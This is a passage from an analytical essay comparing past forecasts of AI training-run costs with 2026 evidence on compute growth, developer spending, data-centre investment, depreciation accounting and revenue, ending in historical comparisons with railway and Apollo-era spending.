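Forecasters also had technical reasons to expect low spending. Earlier in 2022, DeepMind had found with its model Chinchilla that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. One team concluded that there would be too little text to train a model with more than about 100 billion parameters, so models would get smaller and use less compute. It expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla.

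This argument holds only if text runs out. Otherwise, training a smaller model on much more text can cost as much as training a larger one. Another team agreed that text was becoming scarce but was unsure why the shortage would last, since developers could turn to video and other data.

One team also expected cheaper compute, better algorithms and the reuse of trained models to hold costs level or reduce them after 2030. But cheaper chips did not hold costs down in the 2010s, because developers used the savings to train larger models.

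### Overtaken before the forecasts closed

Hadshar cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in August 2022. If that is right, the record training cost had passed the superforecasters' median for 2024 two months before the tournament closed. OpenAI had not yet released the model, and outsiders did not know how much the company was spending on it.

The size of the forecast's error depends on how GPT-4's cost is counted. Cottier and colleagues' amortised estimate of $40 million is only slightly above the median forecast. At rental prices, the cost comes to about $80 million, already more than the superforecasters' high figure for the end of 2024.

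The question covered unreleased models, so GPT-4 counted from the day its training ended. Hadshar could not tell whether the participants doubted that the largest runs were secret, overlooked the possibility or misunderstood the rules. One argument for lower spending was that the most expensive experiments might never become public, which suggests at least some confusion, because secret runs counted. If the largest unreleased run was two to eight times the size of the largest published one, as Cotra had guessed, $35 million becomes $70 million to $280 million. That is close to her conservative forecast for 2025 but far below the main forecast of $1 billion.

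The figures also come from few people. Of the 80 superforecasters, 31 or 32 answered each question that Hadshar compared with Cotra's model. The comparison with Epoch AI's model used answers from 14 to 19 experts, of whom only five to seven specialised in AI. Hadshar reports that about a third of the experts who answered worked in fields other than AI or general existential risk, so the experts' $60 million is better evidence of what a small, mixed group thought than of what AI researchers expected.

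Some participants also used poor data. On the companion question about the price of compute, one team reported that five of its eight forecasters had relied on an outdated list of chips, so some of them predicted future prices worse than those already available.

The forecasters also underestimated AI progress on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. On four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts had given 24.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. A review that the journalist Kelsey Piper co-wrote found that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised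 machine-learning researchers too.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes the rules' success partly to its choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Training costs had been tripling every year, so a method that assumes small changes predicted them much less accurately.

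## Which ceilings were broken

By November 2026, researchers and companies had published enough data to check most of the five forecasts. The data cover the growth of compute, the cost of single training runs and the industry's total spending. Some forecasters were right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

### The end of the 3.4-month trend

Carey, Pesenti, and Lohn and Musser all argued that the growth OpenAI reported in 2018 could not last, and they were right. OpenAI had reported that compute was doubling every 3.4 months, which is about 11.5-fold growth a year. Using data to May 2024, Epoch AI found that the compute of frontier models had grown only 4.2-fold a year since about 2018, doubling in just under six months. It defined frontier models as those in the top ten for compute when they came out.

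The date of the slowdown is uncertain, with an 80% interval from October 2016 to August 2019. Language models started from a low base and grew faster for longer, catching up with the largest systems of other kinds around mid-2020. After that, the largest language models grew about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives fivefold growth a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

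When GPT-3 came out in 2020, its training compute was already about 300 times below the old trend. The next table projects forward from GPT-3's 3×10²³ FLOP at three growth rates and compares the results with Epoch AI's compute estimates for two later models.

| | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 2.8×10²⁶ FLOP | 1.7×10²⁷ FLOP |
| Fivefold a year | 3×10²⁵ | 8×10²⁵ |
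| Fourfold a year | 1×10²⁵ | 4×10²⁵ |
| Estimated compute used | 2×10²⁵ | 5×10²⁵ |

GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both fall between the lines for fourfold and fivefold growth. Even starting from GPT-3, growth at the old rate would have put GPT-4 at 14 times its actual size and Gemini Ultra at 34 times.

The measured growth rate after 2018 depends partly on whether DeepMind's Go programs are counted. Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. Including them lowers growth after 2018 to 3.3-fold a year and makes the break in the trend look sharper. OpenAI's trend ended at AlphaGo Zero, an unusual endpoint that accounts for part of its fast growth rate.

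Epoch AI suggests that before 2018 researchers were using little of the hardware already available and could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build, and this slowed growth. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, but a shortage of money doesn't seem to have caused the slowdown, since runs still cost only about $10 million at the time.

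Even forecasts that allowed for the slowdown could be too low. In 2022, Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla made a median projection of 10^25.9 FLOP for the largest training run of 2025. Gemini Ultra reached about 60% of that in December 2023, and if the record had kept growing fourfold a year, it would have passed the projection the following spring.

### What the largest runs have cost

Developers rarely publish the cost of a run, so the figures come from outside estimates. Cottier and colleagues started with 276 notable models released between October 2015 and December 2023 and kept the 41 that ranked in the top ten for compute on release. They priced each model's chips using a collection of 142 prices for 24 kinds of hardware, added 23% for the network that connects the servers, and amortised the total over the run. They then added the cost of electricity, which they estimated from the chips'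 rated power, the share of that power the chips usually draw, and the overhead of the data centre.

The trend line through these costs rises 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Release dates explain only 58% of the variation, so the costs of individual models can lie far from the line.

Cottier and colleagues had to value Google's TPUs at an estimated production cost, which makes the company's models the hardest to price. On this estimate, Gemini Ultra looks cheaper than GPT-4, though it used about 2.5 times as much compute. Leaving out the models trained on TPUs raises the growth rate of training costs to about threefold a year.

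Epoch AI's current figure is higher again, at 3.5-fold a year. It agrees with two other rates on the same page. Compute grows fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, so costs should rise by about 5 ÷ 1.49, or 3.4-fold, a year.

The newest model with a published training cost estimate is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. This is a press estimate, not a figure from OpenAI. It is based on 100,000 Nvidia chips running for 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 an hour each, which comes to $540 million to $1.01 billion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* also gives the number of chips as 100,000.

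| Model | Released | Amortised cost | Cost at rental prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | – | $1.65 million to $12 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | about $80 million |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | $30 million | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | perhaps $250 million to $500 million | $500 million to $1 billion |

The low figure for GPT-3 is Lohn and Musser's cost estimate, which assumes the chip runs at its full advertised speed. The high figure comes from *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. The amortised figure for Astra is half the rental price, which is the average ratio Cottier and colleagues found.

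Astra cost less than either growth rate would predict. From GPT-4's $80 million, growth of 2.5-fold a year, the rate for rental prices, leads to about $2 billion by September 2026, and 3.5-fold growth leads to more than $6 billion. Infobae's range implies growth of only 1.7- to 2.1-fold a year. Some company may have trained a more expensive model without publishing the details, or the estimate may leave out part of Astra's training. But the International AI Safety Report also put the cost of leading models in the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, so the cost of single runs may have grown more slowly than the trend.

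### One billion, thirteen billion, twenty billion

Astra's cost reaches $1 billion only at the top of Infobae's range. Cottier and colleagues had expected the most expensive publicly announced model to have an amortised cost of about that much by the start of 2027. They also report that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expected spending of close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024 and up to $10 billion within two years. Amodei knew his own company's plans, so his statement deserves some weight, but no published estimate for a 2024 run comes close to $1 billion.

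Including the cost of experiments makes it more likely that someone has passed $1 billion. If developing Astra took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, the ratio Cottier and colleagues used for earlier models, the total cost was between $600 million and $4 billion. This total is fairer to compare with Carey's $20 billion ceiling, because he counted trial runs as part of the experiment, and it is still at most a fifth of that ceiling.

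No known training run has cost as much as $13.25 billion, Lohn and Musser's figure for the Higgs search, or $20 billion, and the next generation may not either. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects the next model to use 400,000 chips, according to Infobae, but gave no date for it. At the same rental price and duration as Astra, that run would cost $2.2 billion to $4.0 billion.

The purchase price of the equipment is much higher. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the typical cost of building a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. Infobae estimates that 400,000 chips would need about 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling, so Astra's 100,000 would need about 0.3 gigawatts and a data centre costing about $11 billion. This figure is rough because it assumes a particular type of server. It is three times the cost of the National Ignition Facility and a little less than the cost of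 the Higgs search.

On the same basis, Huang's next run would need a data centre costing about $45 billion, more than twice Carey's limit for companies. A data centre of nearly that size already exists. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. It is the largest known AI data centre, and Epoch AI describes the largest as approaching a gigawatt. A company that used a little over half a gigawatt for one run would be using buildings and machines worth more than $20 billion.

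### What the developers spend in a year

OpenAI and Anthropic train and serve some of the most capable models, and most of their computing costs come from work other than final training runs. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI's cloud computing bill would exceed $15 billion in 2025, about three times the previous year's, and puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion. The table's figures for Anthropic come from Epoch AI and from a summary of the company's share-sale filings by Sacra, a research firm.

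| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | – | about $5 billion | over $15 billion | about $50 billion |
| Anthropic | $433 million | – | $4.4 billion (January–September) | $18.8 billion (January–September) |

A November 2026 analysis by Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, almost all for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*.

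Much of this money goes to development. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion and free use at most $640 million, leaving at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

According to these accounts, Anthropic spent $6.6 billion in the first half of 2026 on compute that did not serve paying customers, so no run completed within those months reached Amodei's $10 billion. A $20 billion run would have cost more than the company spent on all its compute in the first nine months of the year, and a $13.25 billion run would have taken 70% of that spending.

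OpenAI's budget is large enough for either, but a $20 billion run would take 40% of its compute for 2026, and Infobae's estimate for Astra is only 1% to 2% of that amount. The published figures don't rule out a larger secret run at OpenAI, but they show that developers' total spending on compute has outgrown the cost of known runs.

### Capital expenditure

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, the four companies that spend most on data centres, expected in late October 2026 to make $720 billion to $740 billion in capital expenditures that year. Charles Fitzgerald, who follows these budgets on his blog Platformonomics, collected the companies' latest guidance in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range. A Turkish market report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık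 yatırım*, puts investment in the first nine months at $497 billion.

| | Spent, January–September 2026 | Guidance for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $175.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $132 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $106 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $83.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $496.7 billion | $720–740 billion |

In the same nine months of 2025 the four companies spent $257.4 billion. Fitzgerald's data imply that about $114 billion of that came in the third quarter. Spending was rising, so the fourth quarter was probably at least as large, which would bring the 2025 total to at least $370 billion. Alphabet expected to spend $91 billion to $93 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and its guidance for 2026 is more than double that.

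The four companies spent at least 1.2% of US GDP in 2025 and will spend about 2.4% in 2026, or slightly less after accounting for economic growth. Both shares exceed the 1% that Carey and Cotra used. These percentages assume a GDP of about $30.5 trillion, the figure implied by Epoch AI's conversion of the Manhattan Project's cost into today's money.

However, those forecasters set 1% as a limit on one training run, and this money pays for much else. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and the rest included spending on warehouses. Cloud data centres run ordinary software as well as AI. All four companies also build outside the United States, so dividing their spending by US GDP shows its scale but does not give its share of the American economy.

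The total also leaves out some AI spending. Meta, for example, owns only 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that it expects to cost $41 billion, and it will lease the buildings. Companies outside the total buy chips too. In May 2026 Epoch AI put AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year. Adding developers' compute bills to these totals would count some spending twice, because the fees that OpenAI and Anthropic pay to cloud companies help cover the cost of the same data centres.

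Only a minority of the chips are used for the kind of work the forecasts covered. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Astra's final run cost about a thousandth of what the four companies will spend in 2026.

The four companies have come closer to a different limit, the cash their operations bring in. In the first nine months of 2026 that was $498 billion, almost exactly what they invested. A year earlier, it had exceeded investment by $144 billion. They can borrow or draw on savings, but they can't keep doubling investment every year out of current income. Fitzgerald still thinks $1 trillion in 2027 is likely unless the industry deliberately slows down.

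### The forecasts against the outcome

| Forecast | What it measured | Ceiling or prediction | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, July 2018 | Cost of the largest experiment | OpenAI's trend can last 3.5 to 10 years at most; limits of $20 billion for a company and $200 billion for a government | The trend ended within about two years; no known run has come near either limit |
| Pesenti, December 2019 | Cost of one experiment | Never nine or ten figures | Broken at nine figures, perhaps at ten |
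| Cotra, 2020 | Cost of the final run at rental prices | $1 billion by 2025, $100 billion by 2040, then 1% of GDP | The first figure came too early; the later ones are untested |
| Lohn and Musser, January 2022 | Cost of a run on OpenAI's trendline | The trend breaks within two to three years; a $13.25 billion run is unlikely soon | Right on both, though the trend had already broken |
| Superforecasters, October 2022 | Compute cost of the largest experiment | $35 million by the end of 2024, $100 million by 2030, $300 million by 2050 | The first two broken, the third probably |

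Astra's cost exceeds Pesenti's ceiling by any method of counting, since even its amortised cost is at least $250 million on these figures. Whether Astra passed the superforecasters' median for 2050 depends on the method. At rental prices it did so 24 years early, but its amortised cost ranges from just below the median to well above it.

Cotra forecast the cost of a single training run much more accurately than the superforecasters did. On her path, the largest run of 2026 costs $1.4 billion, which is 1.4 to 2.8 times Infobae's estimate for Astra. The superforecasters' medians imply about $50 million for the end of 2026, and Infobae's estimate is 10 to 20 times that.

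The largest ceilings remain untested because nobody has tried to pay for a run near any of them. A $1 billion run is as consistent with a limit of $20 billion as with one of $2 trillion. But Carey's reason for choosing $20 billion is weaker now that OpenAI alone plans to spend two and a half times that much on compute in a year.

### What slower growth did not mean

Lohn and Musser, Thompson and colleagues, and Garfinkel also expected progress to slow, or to come mainly from better methods, once compute growth slowed. This prediction proved less accurate than the calculations behind it.

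Compute growth slowed only to about fivefold a year, a doubling time of 5.2 months. At that rate, the 300,000-fold rise that OpenAI had reported takes about eight years, compared with about five at the earlier doubling time of 3.4 months. Since 2020, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about 10,000-fold.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that increases in scale accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade. Crox assumed that compute rises fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold. On those assumptions, growth in spending, excluding the effect of cheaper chips, supplies about 45% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

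Lohn and Musser still had a point about methods. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. This large gain came from a new way of training and using models, but reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, and the companies that built them bought chips even faster than before.

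## Why a research budget was the wrong limit

Carey set his limit for companies at $20 billion because Amazon and Google each spent roughly that much on research in a year. The companies that now build data centres for AI pay for them from a different budget, which has no fixed size.

### Expense and investment

A research budget goes mostly on salaries, services and materials that a company uses up within the year. These are expenses, and the company subtracts all of them from that year's profit. Capital expenditure buys assets that last, such as a data centre, which the company can use, rent out or sell for years. The company subtracts the price of an asset from its profits a little each year, as depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a chip that costs $40,000. The buyer pays the same price however long the chip is expected to last, but it adds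 $10,000 a year to reported expenses if the owner expects it to last four years and $5,000 if the owner expects eight.

According to its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, Alphabet, Google's parent company, spreads the cost of an asset evenly over its useful life, starting when the asset is ready for use. But it treats the cost of developing software as an expense until shortly before release, and what it records as an asset after that is too small to matter. If it handles AI models like its other software, a new model adds almost nothing to the balance sheet, while the chips that trained it stay there for years.

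The four largest builders of data centres use similar depreciation schedules for their machines but quite different ones for their buildings. Amazon's figures come from the copy of its filing on EdgarTools. Microsoft's come from Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* and, for the latest change, from CFO Dive.

| | Servers and network equipment | Buildings | Latest change |
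|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | generally 6 years | 7–40 years | – |
| Amazon | 5–6 years | up to 40 years | Some servers cut from 6 years to 5 in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2–6 years | 5–15 years | Data centres and offices raised from 15 years to 25 from fiscal 2027 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for some servers | – | Raised to 5.5 years in January 2025 |

Amazon and Meta changed the useful lives of their servers in opposite directions in the same month. Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI, according to its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* puts the effect at $1.4 billion of extra depreciation in 2025. Meta expected its longer lives to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

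While a company is investing more every year, its depreciation lags far behind its spending. Alphabet's depreciation in 2025 was $21.1 billion, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Depreciation of Alphabet Inc. from 31 Dec 2021 to 31 Dec 2025*, while its capital expenditure was about $90 billion, according to its letter to shareholders. It also ended the year with $78.6 billion of assets, such as unfinished data centres, that were not yet in service and so had not started to depreciate. If Alphabet kept investing $90 billion a year, its yearly depreciation would eventually rise to nearly that amount.

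The lag before spending reduces profits is getting shorter at Microsoft. About 75% of its capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 went on short-lived assets such as processors, up from half in the same quarter a year earlier, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期*. These assets are depreciated over six years at most, so their cost will reduce Microsoft's profits sooner than the cost of a building would.

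### A $10 billion cluster

Suppose that a company builds a cluster for $10 billion, writes it off evenly over five years and uses all of it for a 90-day training run. The run's share of the cost is

$10 billion × (90 ÷ 365) ÷ 5 ≈ $0.49 billion

That is about 3% of the $16.6 billion that Carey gives for Google's yearly research budget, and a research director could plausibly approve it. But the company had to find $10 billion, half of Carey's ceiling, before the run could start.

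For a single 90-day run to be charged $20 billion, the cluster would have to cost about $400 billion, more than half of what the four companies plan to invest in 2026 by Fitzgerald's count. Carey's ceiling therefore permits a $20 billion cluster if it applies to the purchase, or a $400 billion cluster if it applies to the charge for one run.

The useful life matters less than this difference, as the next table shows for the same cluster and run. The fourth row uses the balance sheet that EdgarTools (2026) reproduces, in which servers and network equipment make up about 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure. The last row uses Cottier and colleagues' rate for a new chip, which loses value fastest at the start.

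| Assumption | Charge to the run |
|---|---|
| Everything lasts two years | $1.23 billion |
| Everything lasts five years | $0.49 billion |
| Everything lasts six years | $0.41 billion |
| 60% lasts six years, 40% lasts 25 years | $0.29 billion |
| Value falls at 32% a year from the start | $0.79 billion |

Even the highest charge is only an eighth of the purchase price, but all the charges depend on the company having another use for the cluster after the run ends. Otherwise, the run would cost the full $10 billion, and Carey's comparison with a research budget would be fair.

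Investors disagree about how long the chips' useful lives are. Michael Burry, known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, estimates that the largest technology companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 because they assume that chips last too long. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal thinks that the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough. A shorter useful life would not change the price of the cluster, but it would raise the amount the cluster has to earn each year.

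### From what a firm can spare to what it expects to earn

A company sets its research budget by how much it can spare. A ceiling based on that amount makes sense for an experiment that no customer will pay for.

An investment has to pass a different test, which is whether the asset will earn back its cost plus a return for investors. If investors want 10% a year, a $10 billion cluster that lasts five years must bring in about $2.6 billion a year after electricity and other running costs. A company that expects more than that can build the cluster, and then more clusters, without cutting its research budget, until it runs out of customers or financing.

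In 2018 a cluster for training large language models would have failed this test, because large language models had few paying customers. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, showed that there was a market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) credits ChatGPT with starting the investment boom, in which Nvidia's AI-related sales grew more than fourfold in 2023.

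Selling models also put the machines to use between training runs. Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its filing for a share sale, so the same machines can train models, run experiments and serve customers. A company can also rent spare machines to a rival. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2.

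Outside investors then raised the limit further than sales alone could have. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 against costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on leaked accounts that the Financial Times verified. OpenAI's operating loss of $20.92 billion was larger than Carey's limit for a company. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, seven times that limit, and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Unlike Google and Amazon, neither company had a profitable older business to draw on. Cotra's method of counting what a company could borrow was much closer to how developers have since raised money, although she too had in mind companies that were already rich.

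OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies, so the rent, including the rent for training, counts as an expense rather than capital expenditure. Their training costs therefore do appear in a research budget, but investors fund that budget.

### What research still takes

The available figures suggest that developers do not use most of their machines to serve customers. If they did, research would be a by-product of a much larger business, and a limit based on research spending would tell us little. The table combines several Epoch AI estimates with early 2026 figures from Anthropic's filing, as reported by Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's 2025 revenue comes from the leaked accounts. MiniMax and Z.ai are two smaller Chinese developers that had to publish their accounts because they sold shares to the public in January 2026.

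| Developer and period | Research and training compute | Compute for serving | Research share of compute | Research compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about $1.8 billion | 74% | 135% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion (projected) | roughly as much | about half | about 70% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | 91% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at least 66% | at least 36% |
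| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 268% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 678% |

These are rough figures. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI relied on press accounts of documents OpenAI showed investors that September, which included projections for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost already spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure. OpenAI had therefore treated part of its research as an investment in its own figures. Anthropic's figures for 2026 include its own staff's use of its models, and the company doesn't disclose how it divides its machines between research and customers.

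But research takes half or more of the compute in every row, so a research constraint still applies in some form. The last column shows who pays for it. In 2024, OpenAI's research compute cost more than its total revenue, so investors covered the difference. By the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was more than twice the cost of its research compute, even though that cost had grown about fivefold in a year.

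The final training run is a small part of research compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three developers spent on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs for their released models. Those runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, whose estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding that model's family lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes the research behind the family.

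Companies behind the leaders might need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this and Z.ai's doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle it. The figures also measure spending, not computation. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

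These shares can be used to correct Carey's limit. If final runs take about a tenth of research compute, a company with a research compute budget of $20 billion a year will spend about $2 billion on final runs for all the models it releases. If half of OpenAI's planned $50 billion of compute spending for 2026 went to research, as in 2025, and 9.6% of that half went to final runs, those runs would cost $2.4 billion in total. Infobae's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is between a fifth and two-fifths of that. The ratios come from earlier years, so the close fit may be partly luck, but $2.4 billion is far closer to the cost of a real run than either $20 billion or a figure based on the size of the data centres.

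Developers probably don't put more into one training run because they could use the same machines to serve customers. Anthropic told prospective investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". In the first half of 2026 it earned almost $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. At that rate, the machines in the $0.49 billion run above could have earned more than $3 billion. This overstates the loss, since new customers might pay less than existing ones, and a company that stopped training would soon have an outdated product to sell. Even so, a developer short of machines gives up revenue for every experiment it runs, and having more cash doesn't change that until it can get more chips.

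Anthropic used at most 27% of its compute to serve customers in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. Some of the fall must come from more efficient serving, but the company could have used the compute it saved to take on more customers, and it evidently used much of it for research instead.

### Does revenue justify the spending?

An investment limit depends on what people expect to earn, and the money will stop if they are wrong. In *This Is How the AI Bubble Will Pop* (2025), the journalist Derek Thompson compared the roughly $400 billion that technology companies were projected to spend on AI infrastructure that year with the $12 billion that American consumers spend on AI services in a year, according to the Wall Street Journal. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Thompson that the big companies were moving large amounts of AI spending off their books into separate legal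 entities, so the published totals were probably too low.

The comparison is lopsided because it leaves out businesses and every other country, and because it sets one year's sales against machines that will last for several. Spread over five years, $400 billion comes to $80 billion a year, which is still almost seven times $12 billion. The companies' spending in 2026 then adds a second, larger layer of depreciation.

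Free cash flow, the money left after a company has paid for its equipment, is a harsher test than profit because it counts equipment spending immediately, while depreciation spreads the cost over years. Amazon's was minus $7.6 billion in the year to June 2026, compared with plus $18.2 billion a year before. In the third quarter, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta was minus $45.2 billion, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to the Financial Times as cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after they reported these results, but lenders and shareholders had not withdrawn. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion, the latter with backing from chip makers, who benefit if the building continues.

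Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence against a limit based on research budgets, because it shows what customers pay. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. In the second quarter, revenue rose 1,368% from a year earlier while compute costs rose 300%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion. That quarter it took in $2.08 for each dollar it spent on all compute, including research, compared with $0.40 at the start of 2025. Anthropic linked the rise to buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so that growth in demand didn't raise its compute bill.

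That explanation also suggests how the ratio could fall. Anthropic's computing bill will jump when the new machines arrive, even if demand doesn't, and the company warns that its margins may shrink. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once fully delivered. Revenue was closing the gap quickly, rising from an annual rate of $46 billion in the second quarter to $67 billion in the third, when it totaled $16.8 billion. But Mowshowitz notes that this quarterly growth of 45% was a slowdown, since revenue had more than doubled the quarter before. Another quarter of 45% growth would bring annual revenue close to the cost of the five deals, before Anthropic pays its staff and the partners who resell its models.

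The cloud companies report strong growth as well. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 36.7% in the second quarter, and its AI business was bringing in more than $25 billion a year. These sales are weaker evidence than Anthropic's because part of them comes from AI developers spending their investors' money. Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. An investor's dollar that OpenAI pays to Microsoft counts as cloud revenue, although it didn't come from anyone paying to use AI.

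So the case for the spending is good at Anthropic but unproven across the industry. Anthropic's customers already pay several times what it costs to serve them, and in the second quarter their payments covered its research too. Its revenue does not yet cover the capacity it has ordered, and under its contracts it must pay Google and Amazon at least $224.5 billion by 2036, however much of the computing it uses.

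## Whether Apollo was the right comparison

How much companies invest depends on how much they expect customers to pay. The government was the only customer for Apollo and the Manhattan Project, and nobody expected either to earn money. Yet Carey and Cotra both based their limit of 1% of GDP on projects of this kind.

### What one government paid for one goal

Stine compared the two projects with federal research on energy technology to help Congress judge whether a similar effort could work for energy. The bomb and the Moon landing were single, clear goals, both answered a threat from a foreign rival, and the government itself would use the result. Energy technology had to find private buyers and serve several goals at once. Federal funding for it peaked at only 0.1% of GDP, but over 35 years it cost more than Apollo, $118 billion against $98 billion in 2008 dollars. The 0.4% of GDP that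 Apollo and the Manhattan Project each reached therefore reflects urgent federal spending on one thing the government wanted for its own use.

It isn't even clear that anyone deliberately chose to spend 0.4%. The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, a fifteenth of the final bill. In February 1944 the leaders of Congress gave the War Department what Stine calls a "blank check", though they knew nothing about the project. They can't have weighed the bomb against its cost, so the final bill doesn't show the most they would have paid.

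In private investment, many firms each spend what they think they can earn back, and nobody sets the total. Several private booms have taken a far larger share of the economy than Apollo did.

### Railways, power and telephones

The economist Melville Ulmer estimated how much American railways invested in *Capital in Transportation, Communications, and Public Utilities* (1960). Justin Fox, a Bloomberg columnist, divided Ulmer's figures by historical estimates of GDP for an article in Advisor Perspectives (2025). Railway investment approached 6% of GDP in the early 1870s, averaged 2.4% over the 1870s and 1880s, and fell to 0.3% in the depression that followed the financial crisis of 1893.

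Britain's railway boom of the 1840s was larger still. FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* puts railway investment at its peak at 7% of GDP, or half of all investment in the country. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies the British railway manias, says almost all the money came from individual investors, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters.

Electrification is harder to measure. The official American series, FRED's *Private fixed investment in structures*, puts spending at $350 million in 1929 and $377 million in 1930, or 0.3% and 0.4% of GDP. The true peak was certainly higher, because the series begins in 1929, long after construction of power networks had started, and leaves out generators and other equipment.

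In *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026), Torsten Slok, chief economist of the asset manager Apollo, gives a telecoms peak of 1.2% of GDP in 2000. This agrees with the World Bank (2026), which reports that the capital spending of publicly traded telecoms companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000.

| | What the figure counts | Peak | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
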